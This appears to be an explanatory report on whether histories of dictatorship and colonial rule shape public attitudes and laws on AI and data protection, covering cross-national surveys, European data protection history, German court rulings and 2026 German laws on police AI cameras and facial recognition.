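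### What kind of AI regulation people want

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey from December 2025 is a more direct measure of what people want governments to do about AI than their general attitudes are. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.59 in China, 5.54 in Britain, 5.40 in the United States, 5.30 in Germany, 5.28 in Brazil, 5.07 in South Africa and 4.77 in India.

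That ranking partly reflects who lives in each country, or at least who answers online surveys there. Support rose with age, income, education and knowledge of AI. After adjusting for these and several other characteristics, Brazil and South Africa were closer than the United States to Britain's level of support, although the differences among the first three could be due to chance. Germany was further from Britain than any country except India. The adjusted ranking therefore no longer suggests that long-established democracies want more regulation, but it doesn't suggest that an abusive past increases support either.

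India's position is uncertain. More than half of the Indian respondents failed an attention check, and because so few less educated people took part, some of those who did were each counted as up to 17 people.

In the conjoint experiment, each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war. Overall, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal to protect people's safety than one to promote innovation. Their other preferences were much weaker. They favoured rules from governments over rules from technology firms by about 3 points, and international over national rules by about the same. The table shows the results by country, with a minus sign where people leaned the other way.

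| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |

These preferences are statistically significant, except for the Chinese and Indian preferences for safety, the Indian and South African preferences about governments and firms, and the American preference on international rules.

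Britain and Germany are the most useful pair to compare because both are rich European democracies, but only Germany had dictatorships in the twentieth century. If those dictatorships had made Germans reluctant to let the state control AI, their preference for governments over firms should be weaker than Britons'. But the two countries' answers to all three questions are nearly identical. Some other difference between the countries could be cancelling out the effect of the dictatorships, but there is no obvious candidate.

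### Economic and historical explanations

Brazil is the best case for a historical explanation. It was under military rule from 1964 to 1985, and it is the only country where people significantly preferred rules written by technology firms. South Africans leaned the same way, and many remember what the apartheid state did with its records. Lundgren and Tallberg instead cite earlier research suggesting that people turn to private alternatives where the state is less able to manage a complex technology.

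Comparing the experiment's three topics helps to choose between these explanations. People who remember an abusive state should distrust it most over policing, because police committed much of the abuse. But respondents in Brazil and South Africa showed a preference for firms only on AI in the workplace, not in policing or war. This fits a belief that companies understand workplaces better than officials do. It doesn't rule out fear of the police, since someone who fears the police may still prefer public rules to rules written by the firms that sell software to them.

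People in China preferred government rules more strongly than people anywhere else. The habituation hypothesis predicts this, but China's government is still authoritarian, so people may be responding to present conditions rather than past ones. Some may also hesitate to criticise the state in a survey.

Trust in government was unrelated to support for regulation, but people with more confidence in their government were more inclined to let it write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg treat the second result as exploratory. Trust therefore seems to affect who people want to regulate AI, but not whether they want it regulated.

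Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that the preference for safety is weak in China and India because people in developing countries with large AI industries put more weight on growth. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* similarly finds that excitement about AI tends to be highest where people most expect it to help their economy, as in Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. Those three countries have quite different pasts. Indonesia was a Dutch colony and Malaysia a British one, while no European power colonised Thailand. However, people who already like AI may expect more from it, so their excitement could be the reason they expect it to help the economy.

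Economic explanations also have gaps. China, Brazil and South Africa are all upper-middle-income countries, but South Africans preferred safety to innovation by 14 points and the Chinese by only about 1. The United States has a larger AI industry than Britain or Germany, yet Americans still put safety well ahead of innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg offered these explanations after seeing the results, and with only seven countries it is easy to find a plausible explanation for each.

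They explain views on international rules by arguing that people in the two leading AI powers have the most to lose from sharing control. Americans had no clear preference, and the Chinese preferred national rules. The other five countries (Germany, Brazil, Britain and its former colonies India and South Africa) all favoured international rules, despite their different pasts. Indians and South Africans were, if anything, keener on them than the British, the opposite of what we would expect if colonial rule made people protective of national sovereignty. People's views on international cooperation mattered more than their country's past. Those who supported cooperation even if it meant giving up some sovereignty preferred international rules for AI, while those who opposed it had almost no preference.

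The preference for international rules was strongest for AI in war, at 5 points, and was under 2 points for policing. These results give little evidence that people who fear their own police want other countries to help set limits on the police.

Culture is another possible explanation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites research in which people were more likely to demand strong oversight of AI in countries with high "uncertainty avoidance" (discomfort with unclear or unpredictable situations), such as Poland, France and Italy. Poland had a communist government until 1989 and Italy a fascist one until the Second World War, but France has had neither since 1945. A dislike of uncertainty could explain attitudes in all three countries, though a turbulent history may be one reason people dislike it.

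Opinion of AI has also changed quickly in recent years. Stanford HAI reports that the share of Germans who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. In India, the share of people who were nervous about AI rose by 14 points in a single year. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*, based on a June 2026 survey, reports that young adults in the United States have become more worried and less excited. These countries' pasts did not change in that time, so something more recent must have changed people's minds, though a dictatorship or colonial government might still affect how worried they were to begin with.

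## Where European data protection law came from

Public opinion on AI seems to depend little on a country's past, but history may still influence lawmakers. Data protection law is a good test of this because European legislators began to pass it in the 1970s, when many of them remembered the Second World War, and it now governs any AI system that uses information about people. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, calls the usual explanation the "fascist legacies theory", which holds that Europeans learned to protect their privacy from their experience of totalitarian rule. If the theory is right, countries with that experience should have legislated before others, and their lawmakers should have cited it as a reason.

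The order of the first laws fits the theory poorly.

| Place | First data protection rules | Dictatorship or occupation since 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse (West Germany) | Act of 1970 | Nazi rule |
| United States | Acts of 1970 (credit reports) and 1974 (federal agencies) | None |
| Sweden | Act of 1973 | None |
| Portugal | Constitution of 1976 | Dictatorship until 1974 |
| West Germany | Federal act of 1977 | Nazi rule |
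| France | Act of 1978 | German occupation |
| Spain | Constitution of 1978 | Dictatorship until the 1970s |
| Britain | Act of 1984 | None |
| Netherlands | Act in force from 1988 | German occupation |

Italy and Greece are missing from the table because neither had a data protection law by 1990. Both had been dictatorships, as had Spain, and Bygrave (2013), in *Transatlantic Tensions on Data Privacy*, notes that all three lacked even rudimentary legislation at that time.

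### Hesse and Sweden

Hesse's parliament passed the world's first data protection law in October 1970. The state government planned to computerise its whole administration by 1980. It wanted to use the technology fully but prevent the "technocratic" forms of rule that might come with it. TIME's popular version gives a different motive, that Hesse was reacting to state spying.

The act created the first data protection commissioner, whose duties covered people's privacy and the effect of computers on how the state was governed. According to the City of Wiesbaden, Hesse's capital, the commissioner supervised only public bodies until 2011. A politician who worried about an overpowerful administration in 1970 may well have had the Nazi state in mind, but people in countries without a Nazi past had similar worries.

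Sweden, a long-established democracy, passed the first national data protection law in May 1973. Swedish newspapers had debated computers and privacy during the 1970 population and housing census. Kerstin Anér, a politician and writer, helped shape the act. *Kerstin Anér, Pioneering Thinker of Data Power* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2024) describes her as a feminist, an environmentalist and a critic of the power that data confers.

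The Swedish act went further than Hesse's by requiring private companies as well as public bodies to get official authorisation to keep computer files on people. Sweden added data protection to its constitution only in 1989, according to CIPIL, a law research centre at the University of Cambridge. Portugal and Spain adopted constitutional clauses first and statutes much later.

### Portugal and Spain

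Portugal adopted a new constitution two years after its dictatorship fell. Article 35 of the official text, Diário da República's *Constituição da República Portuguesa* (1976), covers the use of computers and comes directly after the article that protects homes and letters. Leiden University's *Portugal* gives a later wording of Article 35, which forbids computer files on a person's political convictions, party or union membership, religious beliefs or private life, except for anonymous statistics.

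These are the facts that a secret police force collects. According to the copy on Legislationline, a database of laws, the constitution also has an article on the trial of agents of the PIDE/DGS, the dictatorship's secret police. The drafters clearly had the secret police in mind when they wrote that article, and probably when they wrote Article 35 too. But this evidence is indirect, because neither article refers to the other.

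There is less evidence linking Spain's clause to its dictatorship. Article 18(4) of the *Constitution* (BOE, 1978) requires the law to limit the use of computers to protect citizens' honour, privacy and full exercise of their rights. The wording alone does not show why the drafters wanted it. Some may have remembered police files under Franco, while others may have copied Portugal or responded to the laws that other European countries were passing. Spain still had no data protection statute twelve years later.

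Timing may also partly explain the two clauses. *Data Protection Law* (Bygrave, 2002) lists data clauses in the constitutions of formerly communist Hungary and Slovakia, but also in those of Finland and the Netherlands. Anyone who wrote or revised a constitution after about 1970 had reason to mention computers. A country usually needs a new constitution after a dictatorship ends, so it can end up with a data clause even if nobody involved was thinking about surveillance.

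### The Dutch population register

The Netherlands has the clearest evidence that memories of state abuse shaped data protection law. *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (Methorst and Lentz, 1936), published in a German statistics journal, described the country's new card system for registering families and individuals. Methorst ran the national statistical office and Lentz was inspector of the population register. A democratic government had built the register for ordinary administration. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used these well-kept records to deport Jews, as DANS's *The history of the GDPR* recounts.

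Before the Dutch census of 1971, the journalist Martin van Amerongen reminded readers that the wartime persecution had run smoothly thanks to the "well-oiled machine" of the population registry, according to *Census forms burned in the street*, a history by the Dutch statistical office (CBS). His article appeared in *Vrij Nederland*, a magazine that had begun as a Resistance paper. In January 1971, 25 organisations called for a boycott of the census. A youth centre sold yellow stars, and one poster showed the interior minister with a Hitler moustache.

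The government agreed to delete details about vulnerable groups after six months and not to prosecute the children of Jews and Resistance fighters for refusing to take part. The second concession is the most direct example in these cases of a government changing its rules because of past persecution.

The protesters had other reasons besides the war. Forms would carry names and addresses, some questions were about religion, disability and income, and the office planned to use a computer for the first time. A government committee had also just proposed giving every resident a number in a central register. The main campaign group, the Committee for Census Vigilance, argued that the census was unnecessary because the existing population registers, the same kind that the occupiers had used, already held excellent data.

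Few people refused. CBS counts just over 23,000 refusals, or 0.2% of the population, and says most others who sent no answers were out on census day. The Dutch data protection act took effect only in 1988, 17 years after the protest and 15 years after Sweden's act. Memories of the war continued to matter for particular kinds of data. In January 1977 the country's municipalities asked the interior ministry to drop religion from the registers, and JTA's *Dutch Ministry Asked to Omit Religion from Population Registry* (1977) reports that they cited the danger to Jews under the occupation. Their immediate reason was that Arab countries were demanding proof of non-Jewish origin from Dutch visa applicants.

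### Honour and dignity

Whitman (2004), in *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy*, argues that European privacy law is much older than fascism. On this account, Americans think of privacy mainly as freedom from the state, especially at home, while the French and Germans think of it as control over how others see them. French and German law therefore protects a person's name, image and reputation, mainly against the press.

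These rights began as aristocratic privileges. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, only people of high rank could expect a court to defend their honour, but everyone else gradually gained the same protection over the next two centuries. In 1868 France made it an offence for a periodical to publish a fact of private life. In Germany, a scandal over photographs of Otto von Bismarck on his deathbed led to a 1907 law that gave people rights over their own image.

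Whitman argues that the Nazi period was part of this development. The regime promised "honour" to every German it considered racially acceptable, and denied it to everyone else. In the early 1940s the standard commentary on the civil code recognised a general right of personality for members of the *Volk*. Courts in the 1950s gave a new constitutional basis to this right, which Nazi lawyers had already endorsed, although German textbooks present it as an achievement of the years after 1945. Whitman also cites a revisionist history in which the post-war doctrine was meant to protect former Nazis.

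Whitman gives reasons to doubt that dictatorship made Europeans especially wary of the state. Germans must register their address with the authorities, which many Americans would find shocking. A 2003 study estimated that French and German authorities tapped phones at 10 to 30 times the American rate, and Italian and Dutch authorities at 130 to 150 times, although legal scholars disagree about whether such figures are comparable.

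Spain's reference to honour fits this account well, but Hesse's act does not, because it regulated government computers, not the press. A tradition that goes back three centuries also cannot explain why legislators acted in the 1970s. Rossi objects that Whitman studied only France and Germany but generalised to the whole continent. He adds that cultural explanations in general are poor at accounting for change and rarely specify how culture produces a law. That objection applies equally to the fascist legacies theory.

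### The same computers and the same experts

Computers explain the timing better. Bennett (1992), in *Regulating Privacy*, compared the United States, Britain, West Germany and Sweden, which had very different pasts but adopted similar principles. He considered five explanations:

- Lawmakers faced the same technology and found the same solutions.
- They copied countries that had acted earlier.
- A small international network of experts agreed on what to do.
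- International organisations promoted common rules.
- Some countries had to act because of what other countries had done.

As Bygrave reports, Bennett concluded that none of these explanations was enough alone but that together they explained a great deal. Two official committees, one British in 1972 and one American in 1973, illustrate the first, since they proposed remarkably similar principles, apparently without working together. Britain's 1984 act illustrates the last. The government feared that countries with data protection laws would stop sending data to Britain, and Bygrave considers this fear decisive.

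Bennett's findings are strong evidence against the view that the content of data protection law is a German or European response to dictatorship, because Americans and Britons wrote much the same principles. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that dictatorship led to stricter enforcement, since countries can agree on principles and enforce them differently. The United States, for example, never gave a federal regulator the powers that European ones have. But Sweden, which had no record of dictatorship, also had a strong regulator, so such a record does not explain this difference either.

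### Regulators and the 1995 directive

The regulators became a political force. Newman (2008), in *Building Transnational Civil Liberties*, credits them with the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which every member state had to write into its own law. Standard theories explain European integration through either bargains between national governments or the combined pressure of EU institutions and interest groups. Neither easily explains the directive, because powerful companies and several governments opposed it.

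Throughout the 1980s the European Parliament asked for a data protection law, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, resisted because it was more interested in building a single market and a European computer industry. National regulators, however, could block the transfer of personal data to countries with weak protection, including several EU members. This could stop a company from sending its own records between its European offices. The regulators used this threat, their expertise and their contacts with each other to press for strict common rules. The Commission proposed a directive in 1990, and the EU adopted it in 1995.

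This account explains developments after the 1970s without relying on memory of dictatorship. Once a country had a regulator, the regulator's officials had professional reasons to want strong rules in other countries. The account does not explain why some countries had created regulators in the first place, and memory of dictatorship could have influenced that decision.

### The best case for memory

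Bygrave gives the best reply, arguing that lawmakers acted because people feared what large organisations might do with computers, not because of computers alone. The "traumas of fascist oppression" were an especially important source of that fear, as were the Watergate scandal in the United States, the size and mystery of early mainframe computers, and George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

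This version of the theory can explain both the timing and the Swedish case. Fascism created the fear, computers gave people a reason to act on it, and Swedes could learn from German history or an English novel. But if people can learn so easily from abroad, a country's own past no longer predicts its laws. Bygrave's argument supports the idea that fascism influenced data protection everywhere, but it gives no reason to expect Germany to be stricter than Sweden.

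According to Bygrave, the general public put only indirect pressure on legislators in most countries, and a small international group of experts had more influence. Some of those experts had lived through the Second World War and may have been thinking of it when they gave technical reasons for a law.

The records suggest that memory of persecution influenced which data people wanted to protect more than it influenced whether or when their country legislated. Portugal banned files on political beliefs, and Dutch municipalities wanted religion removed from the registers. In both countries, earlier rulers had used that information to persecute people. Neither country passed a general data protection law quickly.

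### One set of rules for different pasts

After 1995, a country's data protection law reveals much less about its history, because the directive set a minimum standard for every member state, whether or not it had been a dictatorship. Portugal's parliament, the Assembleia da República, stated in the title of its *Act on the Protection of Personal Data* (1998) that it was putting the directive into Portuguese law. Italy, Spain and Greece, which had shown little interest in such laws before, had to meet the same standard as Sweden.

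The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, leaves even less room for national history because it applies directly in every member state. A scandal during the negotiations also did much to shape it. According to Rossi, technology companies were persuading the European Parliament to weaken the proposal until Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence in June 2013. Coverage of internet privacy tripled in leading newspapers in the five largest EU countries, and in March 2014 the Parliament voted for a much stricter text. Rossi thinks campaigners could draw on an existing European culture of privacy, so the past may have helped them, but the surveillance that outraged people was current and mostly foreign.

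The EU's rules have also spread to other continents. Both the directive and the GDPR restrict transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, which gives other governments a commercial reason to adopt similar laws. Newman finds in *Protectors of Privacy* that far more countries have followed the EU's approach than the American one. Bennett and Raab (2018) observe in *Revisiting "The Governance of Privacy"* that governments around the world now use the same policy tools, whatever their legal traditions. A former dictatorship with a law like the GDPR may therefore have passed it to trade with Europe.

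National history is more likely to matter where EU law leaves governments a choice. The GDPR does not cover national security, which remains each member state's responsibility. A separate EU directive on policing leaves more room for national rules than the GDPR does. Constitutional courts can also set stricter limits on their own governments, as Germany's did in its 1983 judgment on the census.

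## Germany: constitutional limits on data and the growth of AI policing

Germany's history and law make it the country where past state abuse should be most likely to lead to strict limits on AI. It had two dictatorships in the twentieth century and has unusually good records of what a secret police did to people. Its Constitutional Court has protected personal data since 1983 and has limited the software that police may use. Yet in 2026 the Bundestag (the federal parliament) and the parliament of Saxony both allowed the police to use AI to recognise faces and behaviour in public places.

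### What Stasi informers did

East Germany founded the Stasi in February 1950. Its most important tool was the unofficial informer, who kept an ordinary job and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi relied more on quiet methods like these than on open violence, and it often pressured people by blocking their education or career.

The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the government, so a simple comparison of counties with many and few informers could mislead. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) avoids this problem by using the large differences in informer density between East Germany's 15 districts. The central government made almost all decisions and the districts carried them out, but informer density varied because each Stasi district office was responsible for its own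 territory and supervised the county offices below it.

Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border therefore had the same laws, schools and economic policy, but could have very different numbers of informers. The borders meant little to the people who lived near them. The government drew them in a rush in 1952, and they disappeared after reunification.

A county might still have had many informers for local reasons, such as a troublesome factory. Lichter and colleagues therefore predicted each county's informer density from the average of the other counties in its district. They used only the predicted part, which reflects the district office's strategy rather than events in the county.

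They found that people from more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less after reunification and were more willing to retaliate when treated badly. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. The effect on trust was small. An increase of one standard deviation in informer density, more than a third of the average density, lowered trust by a tenth of a standard deviation. The same increase reduced income by €84 a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Lower education explained much of the economic damage.

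### A disagreement about trust

D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber (2022), in *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)*, also compared counties along district borders. They had informer figures for 203 of the 209 county offices and used the same long-running household survey as Lichter and colleagues. The survey reached East Germans in June 1990, before reunification, so the researchers knew where people had lived under communism.

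People from heavily watched counties were more likely to report, almost 30 years later, that someone had denounced them to the Stasi. They were also more conformist. They described themselves as less impulsive and less inquisitive, more often held mainstream political views, and felt more strongly that other people controlled their lives. They worried more about immigration and about new institutions such as the euro. They were also more cautious with money. A one-standard-deviation increase in informer density made a household 3.6 percentage points more likely to hold fixed-interest savings, which had been almost the only way to save in East Germany.

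But D'Acunto and colleagues found no link between informer density and trust. They also found none with education or wealth, although Lichter and colleagues had found that surveillance reduced both education and income. The studies differ in details that could matter. For instance, D'Acunto and colleagues looked only at heads of households and used different control variables. When an effect is as small as a tenth of a standard deviation, such choices can determine whether a study finds it. It seems safer to conclude that heavy surveillance affected people in some way than to say exactly how.

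The disagreement matters for AI law because the two findings suggest different attitudes to police AI. People who trust institutions less might want tighter limits on it, as the wariness hypothesis predicts. People who learned to conform might tolerate it, as the habituation hypothesis predicts, or might dislike AI simply because it is new. Neither study included questions about AI, cameras or police powers, so neither can show which of these attitudes people hold.

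Both studies would also miss any wariness that all East Germans shared, because they only compare East Germans with each other.

### The census judgment of 1983

The right that German courts now apply to police software originated in West Germany, before the public gained access to the Stasi's files. West Germany planned a census for April 1983. The census law let local authorities use people's answers to correct population registers, and let officials pass some of the data to other government bodies. Hundreds of citizens' groups called for a boycott.

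Some of the protesters pointed to the Nazi census of 1939, but West Germans also had more recent reasons to worry. In the 1970s the police had searched computer records for members of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, and the authorities had checked the political views of applicants for public jobs. The approach of 1984 also prompted many references to George Orwell's novel.

The Constitutional Court suspended the census two weeks before it was due to begin. In its final judgment that December, the court reasoned that no piece of personal data is trivial any more, because a computer can combine details that are harmless on their own into a nearly complete picture of a person. People who don't know what the state has recorded about them will try not to attract attention. Someone who expects the authorities to register their presence at a demonstration may stay at home. This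 harms both the person and democracy, which depends on citizens who are willing to take part.

The court therefore derived a right to informational self-determination from two rights in the West German constitution of 1949, human dignity and the free development of one's personality. Its drafters had put human dignity first in response to Nazi rule, so past state abuse influenced the judgment indirectly, through a text that was 34 years old. The Stasi can hardly have been the cause, because East Germany came under the court's authority only with reunification in 1990, and former East Germans gained the right to see their files only in 1992.

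From the start, the court allowed the new right to be restricted for an important public purpose, provided that a clear law set out what the data were for and the intrusion was proportionate. It accepted most of the census and rejected mainly the use of the answers to correct local registers. West Germany held the census in 1987 under a revised law.

### The 2023 ruling on police data analysis

Forty years later the court applied the same right to software that searches police data. Hesse, the pioneer of data protection law, was also the first German state to buy Gotham, a program made by the American company Palantir. Such programs connect databases that the police used to keep separate, so officers can quickly find links between people, addresses, vehicles and phone numbers. Hesse gave its police a legal basis for this analysis in 2018, and Hamburg followed in 2019.

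On 16 February 2023 the court declared Hamburg's rule void and Hesse's incompatible with the constitution. It held that the police could not freely reuse data they had collected for a different purpose. It also saw a separate problem in the analysis itself, which could produce new knowledge about a person, sometimes close to a full profile, and could draw in witnesses, victims and others who were not suspected of anything.

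The court therefore set stricter conditions for more intrusive analysis. Police may use wide-ranging analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life and liberty, and only when there are specific signs of a danger. If legislators want to let police use the software earlier or for lesser crimes, they must restrict which data it may search and what kinds of analysis it may perform. The court also asked for special safeguards for self-learning systems, because officers may be unable to trace how they reached a result.

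The court set real limits on police AI, based on a constitutional right that goes back to the experience of dictatorship, but it did not forbid the technology. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, points out that in almost three dozen earlier decisions on what the police and intelligence services may do with information, the court likewise told legislators to improve the law rather than rejecting the tool altogether. After the 2023 ruling, the federal government and the states began a wave of new laws on data analysis. States that had never had such a power could use the judgment as a guide to drafting one.

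### AI cameras at railway stations

In 2026 the Bundestag revised the law governing the federal police, who are responsible for railway stations, airports and borders. Most of the old law dated from 1994. The new law lets police use software to search camera footage for movements that suggest danger, such as someone raising a fist, drawing a knife or falling onto the tracks. It also allows live facial recognition. According to *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, a page by the vote-tracking group abgeordnetenwatch, police may use it only under narrow conditions, such as an urgent danger to someone's life or a search for certain missing people, and normally need a judge's approval.

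The governing parties, the centre-right CDU/CSU and the centre-left SPD, added both AI powers only days before the Bundestag voted on 10 July. DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026) quotes Michael Kolain, of the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy in Berlin, who complained that the parties had consulted neither experts nor the data protection commissioner. The bill passed, but the result did not count because the law needed a majority of all members, not just those present, and nobody had checked whether it had one. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reports that the Bundestag repeated the final vote on 25 September and that the Bundesrat, which represents the states, also approved the law.

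The second time, 322 members voted for the law, six more than the 316 it needed. 134 voted against and 118 abstained. The Greens and the socialist Left Party opposed it, along with three members of the far-right AfD. Most of the abstentions must have come from the rest of the AfD, because the governing parties hold only slightly more than half the seats and needed nearly all their members to pass the law.

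Supporters spoke mainly about crime. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2026), the official transcript of the July debate, records Alexander Throm of the CDU/CSU saying that stations must not become places of fear. Ingo Vogel of the SPD cited about 5,600 violent offences on trains and at stations in the previous year. His colleague Sebastian Fiedler stressed the safeguards, including judicial control and an evaluation after two years. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, argued that the cameras serve freedom because people need safe stations and airports to travel freely.

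Irene Mihalic of the Greens replied that the law cut deeply into fundamental rights without making anyone noticeably safer. Clara Bünger of the Left called it an authoritarian restructuring of the state. She asked members to imagine the software mistaking a passenger for a pickpocket because they were pacing the platform, waiting for a train that was two hours late. Christopher Drößler of the AfD agreed that the police needed a new law but objected above all to political vetting of police applicants. He also accused the CDU/CSU of building a surveillance technocracy.

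Mihalic and Bünger both argued from the constitution in their speeches, and neither mentioned the Stasi, East Germany or the Nazi state. Bünger, Vogtschmidt and colleagues (2026) also argued from the constitution in *Nein zu biometrischen Massenerkennungssystemen*, a Left Party motion against a related plan for facial recognition in criminal investigations. Outside parliament, Kolain compared the new powers to those of China, Iran and Russia. If memories of the Stasi were a powerful argument in German politics, opponents of live facial recognition would have had good reason to use it in this debate.

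Their silence about the Stasi doesn't prove that they had forgotten it, since a German politician who warns of an authoritarian state may expect the audience to make the connection. The parties' histories are not much help either. The Greens, who merged in 1993 with Alliance 90, a group that grew out of the East German opposition, voted against the law. But so did the Left, which is partly descended from the party that ruled East Germany and gave the Stasi its orders.

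### Saxony's police law

Saxony is a better test of East German memory, because most people over 50 there grew up with a secret police. On 24 June 2026 its parliament passed a new police law by 60 votes to 53. The law allows an analysis platform similar to Gotham, though from another supplier. It also lets the police track people across several cameras, recognise faces and behaviour, compare faces and voices with material on the internet, and put spyware on phones to read messages.

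Pitz reports that the CDU, all but one of the SPD's members and most of the BSW's, a party that had split from the Left, voted for the law. The Greens, the Left and the AfD voted against it. The AfD's reasons may have differed from those of the other two parties, since Saxony's domestic intelligence service has classified its Saxon branch as right-wing extremist.

Armin Schuster, the state's interior minister, argued that the law kept Saxony exactly in line with other German states. Albrecht Pallas of the SPD said that the police could no longer work through the growing mass of digital data by hand, and that no other state would have such detailed rules for police AI. This detail is probably a result of the 2023 ruling, which made vague rules risky. Saxony also had to respond to a January 2024 ruling by its own constitutional court, and Rico Gebhardt of the Left complained that the government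 had presented its draft very late after that ruling.

Many critics outside parliament talked about the future. Dirk Engling, a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, warned that the law was building the infrastructure for the "techno-fascism of tomorrow". Others asked who would control the new powers after the next election. The AfD is one of the largest parties in the state, so this question is practical and does not depend on memories of the Stasi. Valentin Lippmann of the Greens objected that AI would now decide whether a person seemed dangerous.

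Eastern states may have been slower to adopt these tools. Bäuerle names Hamburg, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia as the pioneers of police data analysis, and all three are in the former West. The pattern is similar for AI cameras. According to Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Einer Demokratie unwürdig*, only Mannheim used them until summer 2025, and Frankfurt am Main and Hamburg followed within a few months. These cities are also in the west. But western states would probably have gone first anyway, because they tend to be richer and have most of Germany's large cities. Even if memories of East Germany did delay such laws in the east, Saxony, an eastern state, still passed one of the most far-reaching.

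### AI for the intelligence services

On 6 July 2026 Germany's interior ministry published a draft reform of the laws on the country's intelligence services that would give them new powers, although one might expect the greatest caution about such services because the Stasi was an intelligence service as well as a secret police. Schwarzbeck reports that the draft would give the domestic service access to surveillance cameras. It would also let both the domestic and foreign services search the internet for faces and voices and analyse large collections of data with AI.

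By mid-November the reform had passed the Bundestag after a heated debate. In *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) criticise how its supporters justified the AI powers. German politicians have used "Zeitenwende" ("turning point") for the threat to Europe since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They argue that the bill treated this sense of urgency as if invoking it were enough to remove the need for many established legal safeguards. They also find it hard to understand why the bill restrains the two services differently, when the domestic one deserves the stricter control.

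One older rule for the intelligence services does come directly from state abuse. The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, could spy on people and arrest them. In 1949 the Western Allies allowed West Germany to set up a domestic intelligence service only on condition that it had no police powers. The rule still applies, but it restricts what the service may do to people much more than the technology it may use to watch them.

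A separate government bill would give federal police forces similar tools to search the internet for faces and analyse large amounts of data automatically. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, reports that experts at a Bundestag hearing on 21 September considered the government's plans unconstitutional and far too broad.

### How long the court takes

Germans often predict that a new surveillance law will end up before the Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026), an interview with Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at the civil rights group GFF, describes the long process that a constitutional complaint against such a law must go through, which the cases below illustrate.

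| Law | Year passed | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 1982 | Suspended it in April 1983, rejected parts in December 1983 |
| Surveillance by the Federal Criminal Police Office | 2008 | Rejected parts in 2016 |
| Bavaria's rule on "impending danger" | 2017 | Heard the case in July 2026 |
| Police data analysis in Hesse | 2018 | Found it incompatible with the constitution in 2023 |
| Police data analysis in Hamburg | 2019 | Declared it void in 2023 |

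The Bavarian rule lets the police act before a specific danger exists. Abendzeitung's *Bundesverfassungsgericht prüft Bayerns Polizeigesetz* (2026) reports that the case also concerns preventive detention and police use of hand grenades. Bäuerle counts two further complaints before the court, both against data analysis laws that legislators passed or revised after the 2023 ruling. Lawyers expect a challenge to the new federal police law, but the police can use their powers while the case is under way.

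The census law is the only one in the table that the court stopped before it took effect. It was also the only one that required every household to do something on a fixed date, which gave opponents a deadline and an easy way to protest, by refusing to fill in the form. AI surveillance requires no action from the people being watched, and they can't easily refuse to be filmed at a station. This may be one reason why the laws of 2026 did not produce a boycott movement like that of 1983.

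Legislators can be slow to react even after the court has ruled. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neustrukturierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2024), an earlier attempt to reform the federal police law, acknowledged that the 2016 ruling also required changes to that law. The Bundestag did not make them until September 2026, in the same law that introduced live facial recognition.

### Voters, judges and memory

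There is little sign that memory of the Stasi or the Nazis restrained German AI policing through pressure from voters in 2026. The two parties that have led every federal government since 1949 voted together for the new cameras, and in Saxony a third party helped them. None of these parties seems to have expected voters to punish it, though many Germans may well dislike the cameras, given the country's below-average support for surveillance in 2016.

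Germany's experience of state abuse has had more influence through judges. Without the right that the court recognised in 1983, Hesse and Hamburg could probably have kept their original rules on police data analysis.

The court also influences laws before it rules on them. Legislators know that someone will probably challenge a new law, so they include conditions that they hope the court will accept. The requirement for a judge's approval in the federal police law and the detailed rules in Saxony are likely examples. Without the court's earlier rulings, the laws of 2026 would probably have been broader.

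Still, the court has mostly decided how the police may use a technology and has seldom banned one outright. Mihalic said in the July debate that a government passes a law and works with it until someone complains, and that everyone starts again when the court strikes it down. Kolain calls this a cat-and-mouse game that has gone on for 30 years. Markus Thiel, a law professor at the German Police University, told DW that he considers the new tools basically unproblematic as long as legislators word the rules well.

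The German case therefore supports a narrow version of the wariness hypothesis. State abuse helped to produce a constitution that lets citizens challenge surveillance laws and judges strike them down, but it has not made parliaments reluctant to pass such laws. The protection depends on somebody bringing a case and on how fast the court decides it. If a challenge to the station cameras takes as long as the challenges to the laws of 2008 and 2018, the government's promised two-year evaluation will be finished well before the court rules.

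## The EU AI Act's limits on facial recognition, and Hungary's law

Germany could allow live facial recognition in 2026 only because the EU AI Act does not ban it completely. The Act became law in 2024, after 27 governments with very different pasts had negotiated it. Most governments of former dictatorships asked for exceptions to the limits on police AI, about as often as the governments of long-standing democracies did. If the wariness hypothesis held for governments, those of former dictatorships would have argued for strict bans.

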